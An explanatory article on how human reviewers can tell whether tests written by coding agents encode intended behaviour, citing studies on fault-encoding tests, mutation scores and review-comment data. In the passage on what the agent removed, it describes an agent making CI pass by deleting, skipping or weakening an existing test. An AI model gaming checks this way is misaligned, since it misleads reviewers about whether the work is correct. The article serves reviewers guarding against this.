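# Human review of test code and its limits as a check on agent-written tests

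## Tests, code review and what changes when an agent writes both code and tests

In code review, someone other than the author inspects a proposed change to a program before the project accepts it. The change may contain production code, which does the program's work, and test code, which runs the production code on chosen inputs and checks the results. People used to write both, but now coding agents often do. A coding agent is a large language model that works in a loop with compilers, test runners and other tools until it reports that the task is complete. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) studied 391 Java repositories and found that about 60% of the merged proposals involving agents changed test code. An agent that misunderstands its task can write both a faulty program and a test that the program passes, and the human reviewer may then be the only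 one able to notice the fault.

### The parts of a test

A unit test exercises one small piece of a program, such as a single function. Suppose a shop charges 5 euros for delivery and wants orders of 50 euros or more to ship free, and a function called `delivery_fee` works out the charge from the order's total. In Python, a test of the borderline case takes three lines:

```python
def test_order_of_exactly_50_ships_free():
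    fee = delivery_fee(50)
    assert fee == 0
```

The first line names the test, and the second runs the production code. The third is the assertion, which compares what the program did with what it should have done. The test passes if the function returns 0 and fails otherwise.

*Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 178 publications, divides a test into a prefix, which sets up the inputs and makes the call, and an oracle, which encodes the expected behavior. The oracle is the standard for judging whether an observed result is right, and here it is the number 0. No testing tool can work that number out from the function alone, because it comes from the intended behavior, which is what the people who asked for the software want it to do, regardless of what the code does now.

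Real functions usually depend on other code or services. If `delivery_fee` fetched its rates from a courier's server, the test would probably use a mock, which replaces the server during the test and returns a prepared answer. The test's author chooses that answer, so the mock can also contain a mistaken assumption.

Developers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of production code that runs when the tests run. Coverage measures the prefix and not the oracle, so deleting the third line of the example would leave coverage unchanged, even though the test would no longer check anything. Most readers of a proposed change see the test results as a green or red mark from continuous integration (CI), the automation that builds the program and runs its tests whenever someone proposes a change.

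### Review in Gerrit and on GitHub

A reviewer works mainly from the diff, a list of the lines that the change adds and removes. The reviewer reads it in a browser, comments on particular lines, waits for the author to revise, and eventually approves or rejects the change. Review systems differ in how strictly they enforce these steps.

Gerrit, the review tool used by Eclipse, OpenStack, Qt and other projects, holds every change in a store of pending changes until enough reviewers have approved it, according to its documentation. Gerrit's published walkthrough describes a default workflow that requires two separate approvals. "Code-Review" normally comes from a person, who votes on a scale from −2 to +2. A change needs at least one +2 and no −2, and two +1 votes do not add up to a +2. "Verified" means that the code compiles and passes its unit tests, and an automated build server usually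 gives it. Projects can alter these rules or drop "Verified", but by default a change that passes its tests still needs a person's approval.

GitHub leaves more to each project. A reviewer of a pull request, GitHub's form of a proposed change, chooses "Comment", "Approve" or "Request changes". GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* explains that a request for changes is only information unless a repository rule makes it binding, and that owners and administrators can merge a pull request that nobody has approved. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, each repository can turn required approvals and required CI checks on or off. A required check counts as satisfied even if CI skipped it.

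GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests, and it applies the same restriction to anyone who assigned Copilot, GitHub's own agent, to the issue that the pull request addresses. These rules bring in a second person only if the repository requires an approval. A merged pull request on GitHub is therefore weak evidence that anyone read it, and even weaker evidence that anyone read its test files.

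### Two ways for a test to be wrong

A passing test shows that the code and the test are consistent for the inputs tested. Suppose the author of the delivery function wrote "more than 50" where the shop wanted "50 or more". For an order of exactly 50, the function returns 5 where the test requires 0, so the test fails and exposes the bug. Now suppose the function is right but the test's author made the same mistake, so that the last line reads `assert fee == 5`. The test fails again, this time on correct code, and somebody investigates and corrects the test.

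If the function and the test contain the same mistake, the function returns 5, the test expects 5, and CI passes. A test that passes because its expected value encodes a bug is called a fault-encoding test. If a developer later fixes the function, the test will fail, and the developer may think the fix is wrong.

The most detailed count of errors in test code predates coding agents. In *An Empirical Study of Bugs in Test Code* (2015), Vahabzadeh, Milani Fard and Mesbah searched the bug reports and version histories of the Apache Software Foundation's open-source projects. They found 5,556 reports of test bugs that developers had since fixed, in 211 of 448 projects (47%). They read a random sample and could classify 443 reports. Of these, 428 (97%) described false alarms, tests that failed although the production code was correct. The other 15 (3%) described "silent horrors", a term the study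 borrows from Cunningham for tests that passed while the production code was, or could have been, wrong.

The 3% figure doesn't show how rare silent errors are, because the sample contains only bugs that somebody noticed, reported and fixed, and nobody has a reason to look at a test that passes. False alarms get attention at once, which may be why the Apache developers resolved test bugs in a median of 2.8 days, compared with 6.4 days for bugs in production code.

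The fifteen silent cases show how small such an error can be. Six tests lacked a necessary assertion, four checked the wrong condition or variable, and five never ran the situation they were meant to examine. One test in the HBase database project had `i` where a loop needed `j`, so its assertion never ran. A test in Jackrabbit, a content repository, was meant to confirm that the program refuses to remove an unregistered name. It lacked the line that makes the test fail when the program doesn't refuse, so it passed either way. Two of the fifteen tests began to fail once developers had repaired them, exposing production bugs that the tests had missed.

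Few if any of these are fault-encoding tests in the strict sense, though the four faulty assertions come closest. Like fault-encoding tests, these bugs produce no signal that would alert anyone. Vahabzadeh and colleagues ran FindBugs, a program that searches code for known patterns of error, on 50 of the test bugs, and it detected none. In *When Testing Meets Code Review*, Spadini, Aniche and colleagues (2018) built a statistical model to predict which files in Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt would have defects. Of the nine attributes they ranked, whether a file held test or production code was the least useful predictor, so there is no case for reading test files less carefully on the ground that they contain fewer mistakes.

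### One author for both

Agreement between code and tests is evidence that the code is correct, because a bug gets through only if both contain matching mistakes. Matching mistakes are less likely when different people read the task separately, but still more likely than one might hope. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programs that separate teams had written to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, apply that result to agents. An agent forms one interpretation of the specification, writes both the program and the tests from it, and revises until everything passes. If the interpretation is wrong, the program and tests can agree with each other while both depart from the specification.

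A little arithmetic shows what this costs. The odds that the code is right, after a test has passed, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio

P(pass | code right) / P(pass | code wrong).

Suppose nine changes in ten are correct, so the odds that a change is correct are 9 to 1, and correct code always passes its tests. If wrong code passes an independent test one time in four, a pass raises the odds to 36 to 1, or about 97%. If wrong code passes nine times in ten, because the test repeats the misreading that produced the code, a pass raises the odds only to 10 to 1, or about 91%. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is general. A test that shares the author's misreading can still catch slips in which the code does something the author didn't intend, but it is very unlikely to catch the misreading itself.

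Expected values can also go wrong when the agent copies them from the code's output without consulting the task. The agent runs `delivery_fee(50)`, gets 5, and writes 5 into the assertion. This test cannot fail when it is written. It can detect later changes to the result, but it is no evidence that the result was right.

Seeing the code alone seems to push a model in this direction. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty solutions to short programming tasks and had five smaller language models write tests for them. They counted a fault as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. When the model wrote its tests in the same session, after the faulty code, the tests detected about 14% of the faults. When it started afresh with only the task description, they detected 25%. Showing the model the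 description as well as the code raised detection by only 1.9 percentage points over showing it the code alone. For most models and set-ups, the tests ran at least 95% of the code's lines, so a reviewer who relied on coverage would have seen almost no sign of a problem.

The experiment used only programs that were already faulty, and 25% is also a poor rate, so the figures do not measure how often an agent's tests mislead in ordinary work. Konstantinou and colleagues infer that the assertions cause the gap, because neither the number of tests nor coverage explains it, but they did not check the expected values one by one. An example in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) is consistent with this inference. A model asserted that a function's result should be false when it was given the buggy version, and true when it was given the corrected one.

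Stronger agents on larger jobs also get little assurance from their own tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 280 sequences of 20 programming requests and graded every submission with hidden tests taken from the original developers. The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Of the submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. The difference between submissions with and without a passing run is somewhat wider, because the 8.6% covers both, but 59% of the failures came after a passing run. Cuadron and Gupta write that the agents "test what they wrote, not what was asked". The most common error on the agents' side was breaking behavior that the request had not touched, which their new tests may not have covered, so wrong expected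 values need not be the main reason that failures got past the agents' tests.

Fault-encoding tests may, however, be uncommon when the requirements are clear and the model is capable. Sion and April had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services from precise specifications, five times each. All fifteen programs were correct, and the researchers saw no misreading shared by code and tests. The tests still left gaps. When the researchers planted 46 faults, the builder's own tests detected 85% of them on average, compared with 95% for tests by a second copy of the model that worked in a fresh session and read the specification before the code. The study covered only three small services, so it doesn't show how uncommon fault-encoding tests are in large projects with vaguer requests.

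People also write tests that follow the code. One developer whom Spadini et al. interviewed in 2018 complained that colleagues usually test what they implemented, not what they should have implemented. But a human author has at least read the task and can answer questions about it. When an agent has written both the code and the tests, the reviewer may be the first person to compare either with the request.

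Review guidance assigns that comparison to people. A copy of Google's code-review guide hosted by Advinans says "Tests do not test themselves", so a human has to make sure they are valid. Research on generated tests reaches a similar conclusion. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that giving models a description of the intended behavior improved their tests, but people still had to check the expected results. Whether reviewers provide this check depends on whether they look at the tests and whether they can tell a right test from a wrong one, which requires learning the intended behavior from somewhere other than the code in front of them.

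## What a reviewer must check to confirm that a test encodes intended behavior

Suppose the shop's request reads "orders of 50 or more ship free, others pay 5". A coding agent responds with the function and tests below, where `delivery_fee` is shortened to `fee`.

```python
def fee(total):
    return 0 if total > 50 else 5

def test_small_order():
    assert fee(20) == 5

def test_large_order():
    assert fee(80) == 0

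def test_order_of_50():
    assert fee(50) == 5
```

All three tests pass, and CI marks the pull request green. Together, the tests run both branches of the function, so coverage is complete. The tests for 20 and 80 are right. The test for 50 is a fault-encoding test because it expects a charge, and a customer who spends exactly 50 should pay nothing.

Models write such tests fairly often when the code is already faulty. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, took 145 past pull requests to three Python libraries (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and planted small faults that the libraries' own tests did not detect. One of the five kinds of fault was a changed comparison operator, like the shop's. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version. Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of these tests passed on the faulty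 code and failed on the original, while 2.4% to 4.8% did the opposite, exposing the fault. Because all the code was faulty and the model was small, these rates don't predict how often a reviewer will see such a test.

The researchers could sort the tests this way only because they had a correct version of the code to run them on. A reviewer has only one version, which may be faulty, so they need other ways to judge the tests. Seven checks would be enough for the shop's pull request, though some need information that a pull request may not contain.

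### The intent and the expected value

The reviewer first needs a statement of what the shop wants. It has to come from outside the change, because the agent's function, comments, tests and summary all follow from one reading of the request. The obvious source is the request itself, if the reviewer can see it. Chu and colleagues likewise recommend that somebody review the expected outputs of generated tests against specifications or developers' feedback.

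According to the copy of Google's guide that Advinans hosts, Google's reviewers should ask whether a change does what the developer intended and whether that intent is good for the users. If the agent meant to write "more than 50", its change passes the first check. Only the second question requires the reviewer to consider what the shop wants.

Reading the tests is a poor substitute for reading the request. Zembrod (2010), in *Test Driven Code Review*, advised reviewers to read the tests first to learn what new code is supposed to do. He was writing about test-driven development, in which the developer writes each test before the code that has to pass it, so the test can't be a copy of the code's output. But a reviewer who learned the shop's rule from the agent's test for 50 would learn the wrong rule and then find that the code follows it.

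The reviewer can work out the expected value from the request without running the code, preferably before looking at the number in the assertion. An order of 50 counts as "50 or more", so the fee should be 0, but the assertion has 5. Running `fee(50)` would not expose this bug, because the function returns 5, which matches the assertion.

Automatic test generators had this problem long before language models. *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests* (Honfi and Micskei, 2017) describes tools that choose inputs by analyzing the code and then record whatever the code returns as the expected value, so the user has to validate every assertion. The paper notes that this is very simple for trivial errors but can be rather complex when the implementation differs only slightly from what its developers intended.

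The arithmetic takes a second in the shop's case, but it could take an hour for a tax calculation or a numerical integral, depending on the inputs. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues of research on how to decide whether a program's output is right, calls this effort the human oracle cost. The survey describes several attempts to reduce it by generating inputs that look like real data. In one of these, by Afshan and others, people judged test strings faster and more accurately when a language model had made the strings more readable. A reviewer can likewise ask the agent for inputs whose answers a person can work out by hand.

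A small experiment suggests that current models can also derive expected values from a written rule. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) took ten real bugs from a Java library, compared the faulty and repaired code, and described each difference as a business requirement. Five language models then generated assertions, which agreed more closely with the requirements than with the behavior of the code. The researchers could write these requirements because they had the repairs, but a new function like `fee` has none, so somebody has to supply the rule.

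### Inputs, mocks and failures

The shop's rule has one boundary, at 50, so a careful tester would try 50 and the values just below and above it. The agent did test 50, but with the wrong expected result. The other two inputs constrain the function very little. A program that gave free shipping from 21, or only from 80, would pass those two tests.

Error cases are also easy to forget. A refund might produce a total of −10, for which `fee` returns 5, but the request includes no rule for negative totals. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) found that even the strongest agents they tried on *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark that includes 90 test-writing tasks, tended to miss edge cases.

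An agent can also write a test for an error that should not occur. Among the fault-encoding tests that Charoosaei and colleagues collected, between 37% and 57% required the code to raise an exception, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing tests. In one SciPy example, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call with default settings crashed, and the generated test recorded the crash as expected behavior. An assertion that an ordinary call must fail is therefore worth checking. Even without the tests that expected exceptions, fault-encoding tests still outnumbered fault-revealing ones by between 2.6 and 4.3 to one.

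The reviewer also has to check whether the test runs the real code. The shop's tests do, because `fee` depends on nothing else. Suppose the function fetched the threshold from a server, and the test replaced the server with a mock that returns 50. If the real server returns the threshold in cents, as 5000, the test passes while customers with orders of 80 euros wrongly pay for delivery. A test can also replace the function under test with a mock and check the mock's prepared answer, which leaves the real function untested.

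Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, searched 2,168 repositories in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript for names such as "mock", "stub" and "fake". Of the commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added a mock, compared with 26% of the others. A reviewer of agents' tests will therefore more often have to compare a mock with the component it replaces, which is usually in a file outside the diff. The extra mocks were not necessarily wrong, and some probably stood in for slow or unpredictable services that any tester would replace.

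Google also wants its reviewers to ask, in the words of the guide hosted by Advinans, "Will the tests actually fail when the code is broken?" A reviewer can check this directly by breaking the code. If `fee` always returned 5, the test for 80 would fail, and if it always returned 0, the tests for 20 and 50 would fail. For a bug fix, it is easier to run the new tests on the old code, where at least one should fail. This method doesn't help with the shop's pull request, because the old code had no `fee` function and every test would fail for that reason alone.

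Agents often write tests too late to see them fail in the normal course of work. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) traced the order of edits in 5,439 patches where agents had changed tests while resolving reported issues. In 52% of the patches, the agent wrote all the tests that survived into the patch after its last necessary edit to the production code. In only 17% did it write at least one of them before that edit, and in the remaining 31% the tests and the edit came in the same step. Unless the agent temporarily undid its work, the tests in the 52% group had run only on finished code.

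### What is missing, and what the agent removed

To find required behaviors that have no test, the reviewer has to list the requirements and look for a test of each. Suppose the shop's request also said "orders from abroad always pay 12", and the agent overlooked it. There would be no code or test for foreign orders, but coverage would still be complete.

Finally, the reviewer must check whether the agent changed or removed existing tests. If the shop already had a test with the line `assert fee(50) == 0`, and it failed on the agent's new function, the agent could make CI pass by repairing the function. It could also do so by deleting the test, marking it to be skipped, changing the 0 to a 5, or loosening the assertion to `fee(50) in (0, 5)`. The old test recorded the shop's intent and was written by somebody other than the agent, so removing it is more serious than not adding a new one.

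Changing an old test is sometimes right, though. A developer who repairs a bug may have to correct a test that encoded the bug and now fails. That correction replaces `== 5` with `== 0`, while the agent's evasion replaces `== 0` with `== 5`. Both edits change one character, and a reviewer can tell them apart only by knowing the shop's rule or by getting a reason for the change and checking it.

Simple counts of test changes don't help a reviewer confirm that a test encodes intended behavior. Milanese and colleagues counted added, modified and deleted lines alike when they measured how often pull requests changed test code. That suits a study of how much testing work agents do, but it counts a pull request that only deletes an assertion the same way as one that adds an assertion.

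The table sets out what it takes to settle each of the seven checks.

| Check | From the diff? | By running something? | Is knowledge of the intent necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a statement of intent outside the code | No, though the pull request may link to one | No | Yes |
| Derive the expected value from that statement | No | No, because the code returns its own answer | Yes |
| Look for boundaries and error cases among the inputs | Partly: the inputs are visible | Partly: coverage reveals branches that no input reaches | Yes, to know where the boundaries belong |
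| See whether the test runs real code or a mock | Usually | Yes, by repeating the test with the real component | Rarely |
| See whether the test fails when the behavior breaks | Sometimes, if the assertion is missing or trivial | Yes, by breaking the code | No |
| List required behaviors that have no test | No | No, because coverage reveals only code that no test runs | Yes |
| Look for deleted or loosened tests, and the reason | The edit, but not whether the reason is good | Partly: the old tests can run on the new code | Yes, to judge the reason |

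### Sensitive tests and right tests

A test is sensitive if it fails when the code's behavior changes, and right if its expected value matches the intended behavior. The test for 50 is sensitive but wrong, and tools that measure sensitivity score it highly.

Mutation testing is the most thorough of these tools. It makes many copies of the production code, called mutants, each with one small deliberate change, and runs the tests on every mutant. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one test fails on it. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. Six mutants of `fee` show the difficulty.

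| Change to `fee` | `fee(20) == 5` | `fee(80) == 0` | `fee(50) == 5` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `>=` | passes | passes | fails |
| `>` becomes `<` | fails | fails | passes |
| `50` becomes `49` | passes | passes | fails |
| `50` becomes `51` | passes | passes | passes |
| `0` becomes `1` | passes | fails | passes |
| `5` becomes `6` | fails | passes | fails |

The three tests kill five of the six mutants. Without the test for 50, they would kill only three, so by this measure the wrong test is the most valuable of the set. The two mutants that it alone kills are the ones with `>=` and with `49`. The mutant with `>=` is the program that the shop asked for, and the mutant with `49` behaves the same way if totals are always whole euros. In that case, the wrong test raises the score only by rejecting correct programs.

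A correct version of the pull request would get the same score. With `>=` in the function and `fee(50) == 0` in the test, the same kinds of change again produce six mutants, and the tests again kill five. The score depends on how well the tests detect changes to the code's current behavior, whether or not that behavior is correct.

Barr and colleagues have definitions that make the distinction exact. They treat a test oracle D as a partial function that accepts or rejects a behavior of the program, "partial" meaning that for some behaviors it gives no verdict. They compare it with a ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. D is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right:

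D(a) ⇒ G(a)  (soundness)

G(a) ⇒ D(a)  (completeness)

Together, the agent's three assertions accept a fee of 5 on an order of 50, which the shop's rule rejects, so they are unsound. They are also incomplete, because they reject a fee of 0 on that order, which the rule accepts. A mutation score depends only on the tests and the program, so choosing better mutants could not make it account for the shop's rule.

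The gap is large in experiments too. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* separates triggering a fault from detecting it. An input triggers a fault if the faulty program's output differs from the correct program's, and the test detects the fault if its assertion then fails. The shop's test for 50 triggers the bug but does not detect it. The researchers collected 6,066 faulty programs written by language models and assembled generated tests that reached the highest available coverage or mutation score. On average, the tests triggered between 32% and 39% of the faults, depending on the measure, and detected only about 1% to 2%. The study deliberately kept faults that fewer than a quarter of the available tests could trigger. This lowers the triggering rates but doesn't explain why the assertions missed more than nine in ten of the faults that the inputs triggered.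 When the researchers hid the code and had models write new assertions from the task description, detection improved by only about 6.6% on average.

Mutation testing also requires every test to pass on the unchanged program, which *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* gives as a reason not to use it on code that may already be faulty. If the agent had written the correct assertion, `fee(50) == 0`, the test would have failed on the agent's function, and a developer would have had to remove it before computing a score. According to Charoosaei and colleagues, many test generators likewise repair or discard any test that fails. The remaining tests may miss the fault or encode it as expected behavior, but they can't expose it.

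Sensitivity is still valuable. The same replication study, which covered 318 methods from Java projects, found that models whose tests had higher branch coverage also detected more real bugs when they wrote the tests from correct code (a correlation of 0.86 across models), but the correlation was weak when they wrote them from buggy code. A sensitive test fails when the behavior it records changes, even if that behavior was wrong, so its value depends on whether someone has confirmed that the behavior is right.

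### Deleting the wrong test

Suppose the reviewer or the agent now deletes the test for 50. The two remaining tests, for 20 and 80, are correct and still run both branches, so coverage is still complete and CI still passes. In Barr and colleagues' terms, D no longer gives a verdict on an order of 50, and everything it accepts is correct. The diff no longer contains a false assertion, but customers with orders of exactly 50 still pay 5.

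Without the wrong test, the bug is harder for someone reviewing the tests to find. The test put `fee(50) == 5` on its own line, where a reader who knew the rule could see the contradiction. Now the reviewer has to think of an order of 50 unprompted or find the error by reading the function. That is feasible when the function is one line long, but in a change of several hundred lines the boundary may depend on code in several files.

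A diff doesn't show a test that nobody wrote, so the reviewer has no line to comment on. Advinans' copy of the Google guide tells reviewers to think about edge cases themselves and to open the whole file when necessary, since review tools show only a few lines around each change. Older tests in the file may cover a case missing from the diff, but a reviewer who doesn't know the requirement won't be able to identify that case by reading the file.

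Some omissions are easier to find because a tool can list the lines that no test runs. These omissions are common in agents' work. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) found that existing tests ran 61.5% of the executable lines that agents changed in Java projects and only 27.0% in Python projects. When agents added or changed tests along with the code, coverage rose in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. But such a tool would not reveal the shop's missing test, because the tests already run every line of `fee`.

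*SWE Atlas* checked agents' tests for both kinds of omission. Raghavendra and colleagues ran each agent's tests on working code, then replaced the relevant code with a stub that does nothing and required the tests to fail. Software engineers also listed the behaviors that each task's tests should cover, and a language model checked the agents' tests against the list. Every model passed the stub check more often than it satisfied the list, by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. All three of the shop's original tests would have passed the stub check, including the wrong one. Only a list that included "an order of exactly 50 ships free" would have exposed the problem, and a person who knew the requirement would have had to write that entry.

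An error and an omission can also sit in a single assertion. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, give the example of a function that should return true if any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. A model wrote a postcondition for it, a general assertion meant to hold for every valid input. With `ret` standing for the function's result, the postcondition amounts to this:

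```python
if ret:
    assert any(abs(a - b) < threshold
               for a in numbers for b in numbers if a != b)
```

If the function returns false, the assertion doesn't run, whatever the list contains, so half of the behavior goes unchecked and no failure reveals the gap. The condition `a != b` is meant to stop the test from comparing an entry with itself, but it compares values rather than positions, so it also skips two separate entries that happen to be equal. For the list [2, 2] and a threshold of 1, the correct answer is true, but the assertion fails. A reviewer could find this second mistake by running the test with that list on a correct function.

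### When nobody wrote the rule down

So far the shop's request has been precise. If it had read "free shipping over 50" and were taken literally, an order of exactly 50 would be charged for shipping, and the agent's function and all three tests would be right unchanged. But whether the test for 50 is right depends on a fact about the shop, which that wording may not settle, because many people say "over 50" without having thought about 50 itself.

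Barr and colleagues sort oracles by where their information comes from, and a reviewer might look in the same places. A formal specification would settle what behavior is intended, but few projects have one. Ordinary documentation is more common, though Barr and colleagues describe it as often partial and ambiguous. An earlier version of the program can serve as a guide if the behavior wasn't supposed to change. Some failures, such as most crashes, are wrong under almost any specification, but whether a fee of 5 is wrong depends on the specification. If none of these settles the question, the last source is a person who knows the field's informal expectations and customs.

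For the shop, that might mean checking its website banner, the terms of sale, or what customer service tells people who complain. These sources can disagree, and any of them can be out of date. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, calls oracles heuristic devices, which help people make decisions but sometimes lead them to the wrong one. A banner that reads "free from 50" is good evidence of what the shop intends, but the marketing department may have written it without asking anyone.

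If the evidence doesn't settle the question, the reviewer has no rule to check the test against. Someone has to set one, and approving the pull request does so by default. The agent's guess then has a passing test, which the next developer will probably take for a requirement. Charoosaei and colleagues warn that a fault-encoding test "makes the faulty behavior look specified". In their simulation, 83% to 91% of such tests still encoded the planted fault at the end of the project history they followed. The projects' own later tests would have exposed the fault in only 6% to 36% of cases.

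Many unwritten details may not matter. If no order total is ever negative, for example, nobody needs to decide what `fee(-10)` should return. A test that records the present result can still be useful, because it will alert a developer who changes the result by accident. This is a reasonable use of generated tests as long as the test's name or a comment makes clear that it records what the code did, not what anyone asked for. Otherwise a later reader can't distinguish it from a test of a real requirement.

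An order of exactly 50 is different, because customers will place such orders and the way the code treats them affects what customers pay. The reviewer can ask the agent why it chose `>`, but the explanation may only restate the reading that produced the code. It is more useful to ask whoever sets the shop's prices and record the answer in the request or the test's name, where the next reviewer can find it. A reviewer with the authority to decide can do so quickly, but must first notice that there is a decision to make.

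## Review records on how much attention test files get

A reviewer has to open a test file to notice a wrong expected value in it. Public review records contain every comment and the file it refers to, but not which files a reviewer read, so researchers have used the comments to estimate how much attention test files get. Most of the records date from before coding agents were common, so they show the habits that reviewers bring to agents' pull requests but are only indirect evidence of how reviewers treat an agent's tests.

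### Comments on test files in Gerrit

Spadini and colleagues downloaded 654,570 reviews from the Gerrit servers of Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt, and kept the 374,071 that changed source code. To compare test and production files, they used only reviews with fewer than 50 files, at least one human reviewer other than the author, and at least one comment. These reviews contained about 357,000 changed files.

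When a review contained both kinds of file, 43% of the production files and 29% of the test files drew at least one comment. Production files averaged 3.00 comments each and test files 1.27. Spadini and colleagues conclude that test files are "almost 2 times less likely" to be discussed, but this treats an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. The odds of a comment are the number of files with a comment divided by the number without:

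production files: 68,338 / 89,169 ≈ 0.77

test files: 29,327 / 72,939 ≈ 0.40

Dividing the first figure by the second gives the odds ratio of 1.90. However, a production file was only about 1.5 times as likely as a test file to receive a comment (43% versus 29%). The two ratios are close when an event is rare, but comments were common in this sample.

Comments were also unevenly spread, with more than half of the files of each kind receiving none. Among files with at least one comment, production files averaged 6.9 comments and test files 4.4. Spadini and colleagues describe the overall difference in the number of comments as statistically significant but small.

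The difference reversed slightly when test and production files were in separate reviews. In reviews that changed only tests, 48% of the files drew a comment, compared with 44% in reviews that changed only production code. Perhaps production code draws attention away from the tests beside it. But people may also submit tests on their own for different reasons, such as covering code they know is untested, and the study distorts the comparison by leaving out reviews with no comments. Suppose ten changes each contain a single test file, and reviewers comment on two of them. The other eight are dropped, so every remaining test file has a comment. A test file reviewed with production code can stay in the sample without a comment if somebody commented on the production file. Some of the difference between 29% for tests reviewed with production code and 48% for tests reviewed alone would appear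 even if reviewers treated tests the same way in both settings.

An agent that writes both a program and its tests will usually submit them together, and test files drew the fewest comments when submitted that way.

Whether a file was a test was the weakest predictor in the defect model that Spadini and colleagues built, so a lower fault rate doesn't seem to justify the fewer comments that test files get. They identified defects from commit messages that mentioned a fix, and scored each attribute by its information gain, which measures how much the attribute reduces uncertainty about whether a file is defective. On a scale from 0 to 1, the amount of recent change to a file scored 0.753, and whether it was a test scored 0.085.

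A low score for file type does not establish Spadini and colleagues' conclusion that it has no association with defects. The method also scores each attribute separately, so it doesn't compare test and production files of equal size. A commit that fixes production code often updates the matching test too, and the count probably treats both files as defective. A test that expects faulty behavior counts as sound if nobody has noticed the error, so the model cannot show how many wrong expected values get past reviewers.

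### The same comparison on GitHub

In *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on six large projects: Pandas, Moby, Spark, Flink, VSCode and TensorFlow. They started with 213,511 pull requests and kept 68,892, leaving out those without a reviewer's comment and those that changed only documentation or configuration. The table compares their results with the earlier ones from Gerrit.

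| Files | Gerrit: share with a comment | Gerrit: comments per file | GitHub: share with a comment | GitHub: comments per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production files, reviewed with tests | 43% | 3.00 | 35.9% | 1.54 |
| Test files, reviewed with production code | 29% | 1.27 | 26.7% | 0.86 |
| Production files, reviewed alone | 44% | 1.64 | 39.3% | 1.49 |
| Test files, reviewed alone | 48% | 2.30 | 38.1% | 1.42 |

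In pull requests with both test and production files, the odds ratio was 1.54, and the ratio of the shares was about 1.3. Sun and colleagues describe attention on GitHub as more balanced than on Gerrit. Test files received slightly fewer comments on GitHub than on Gerrit, but the drop was larger for production files, which narrowed the gap. For files reviewed alone, the small advantage that test files had on Gerrit disappeared on GitHub, where the odds ratio was 1.05. The two studies cover different projects and years, so the platform may not be the reason for these differences.

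The projects differed so much that the average describes few of them. In TensorFlow's mixed pull requests, the odds ratio was about 0.94, so test files were slightly more likely to draw comments than production files. In VSCode it was about 2.9 in favor of production files. VSCode's reviewers left only 236 of their 24,796 comments on test files, about 1%, although test code made up 12% of the changed lines. Sun and colleagues found a similar imbalance in Grafana and suggest that the language may matter because both projects are written mainly in TypeScript, but two projects are too few to tell.

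Spadini and colleagues published only combined figures for Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt, so readers can't tell whether all three projects showed the same pattern. The Gerrit result may mostly describe OpenStack, which supplied 89% of the comments in their data before the final filters.

Some of the gap may come from the order in which review tools list files. Gerrit and GitHub sort changed files alphabetically by path, and Java projects usually keep production code under `src/main` and tests under `src/test`, so the tests come last. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) studied 138 Java projects and found that files further down the list drew fewer comments. They then modeled the comments on each file, controlling for its position, lines added and deleted, and the number of people commenting. The coefficient for test files was −0.707 in log odds, so a test file had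 about half the odds (e^(−0.707) ≈ 0.49) of drawing a comment that a production file of similar size and position had. Position and size therefore don't explain the whole gap, though the model had no measure of how hard the code was to understand.

In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analyzed 330,343 pull requests that changed more than one file. They found that with each additional file, the odds that any given file would draw a comment fell by about 8.7%. If that rate holds throughout, eight more files cut the odds roughly in half. An agent that adds many test files to a change may therefore reduce the attention each one gets, although Rahman and colleagues did not study agents' changes separately.

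### Before and after GitHub Actions

A reviewer who sees that the tests passed in CI may feel less need to read them. Sun and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing each project before and after it adopted GitHub Actions, an automation service that GitHub introduced in 2019 and many projects use for CI.

They dated adoption by the first GitHub Actions configuration file in the repository. They ignored the 15 days on either side of that date, when habits might have been unsettled, and divided roughly a year before and a year after into 30-day periods. For each project and period, they calculated the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. This number is 0 if production and test files are equally likely to draw comments, and it rises as comments shift toward production code. They then lined up the projects by adoption date and fitted a regression:

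ln(OR) = β₀ + β₁ · Time + β₂ · Post + β₃ · TimeAfter + β₄ · TestShare + project + error

"Time" counts the periods from the start, so β₁ is the trend before adoption. "Post" is 0 before adoption and 1 afterwards, so β₂ is the jump at adoption. "TimeAfter" counts the periods since adoption, so β₃ is the change in the trend. "TestShare" is the average proportion of test files in that period's pull requests. The project term is a separate constant for each project, which accounts for lasting differences between projects, such as language and review customs.

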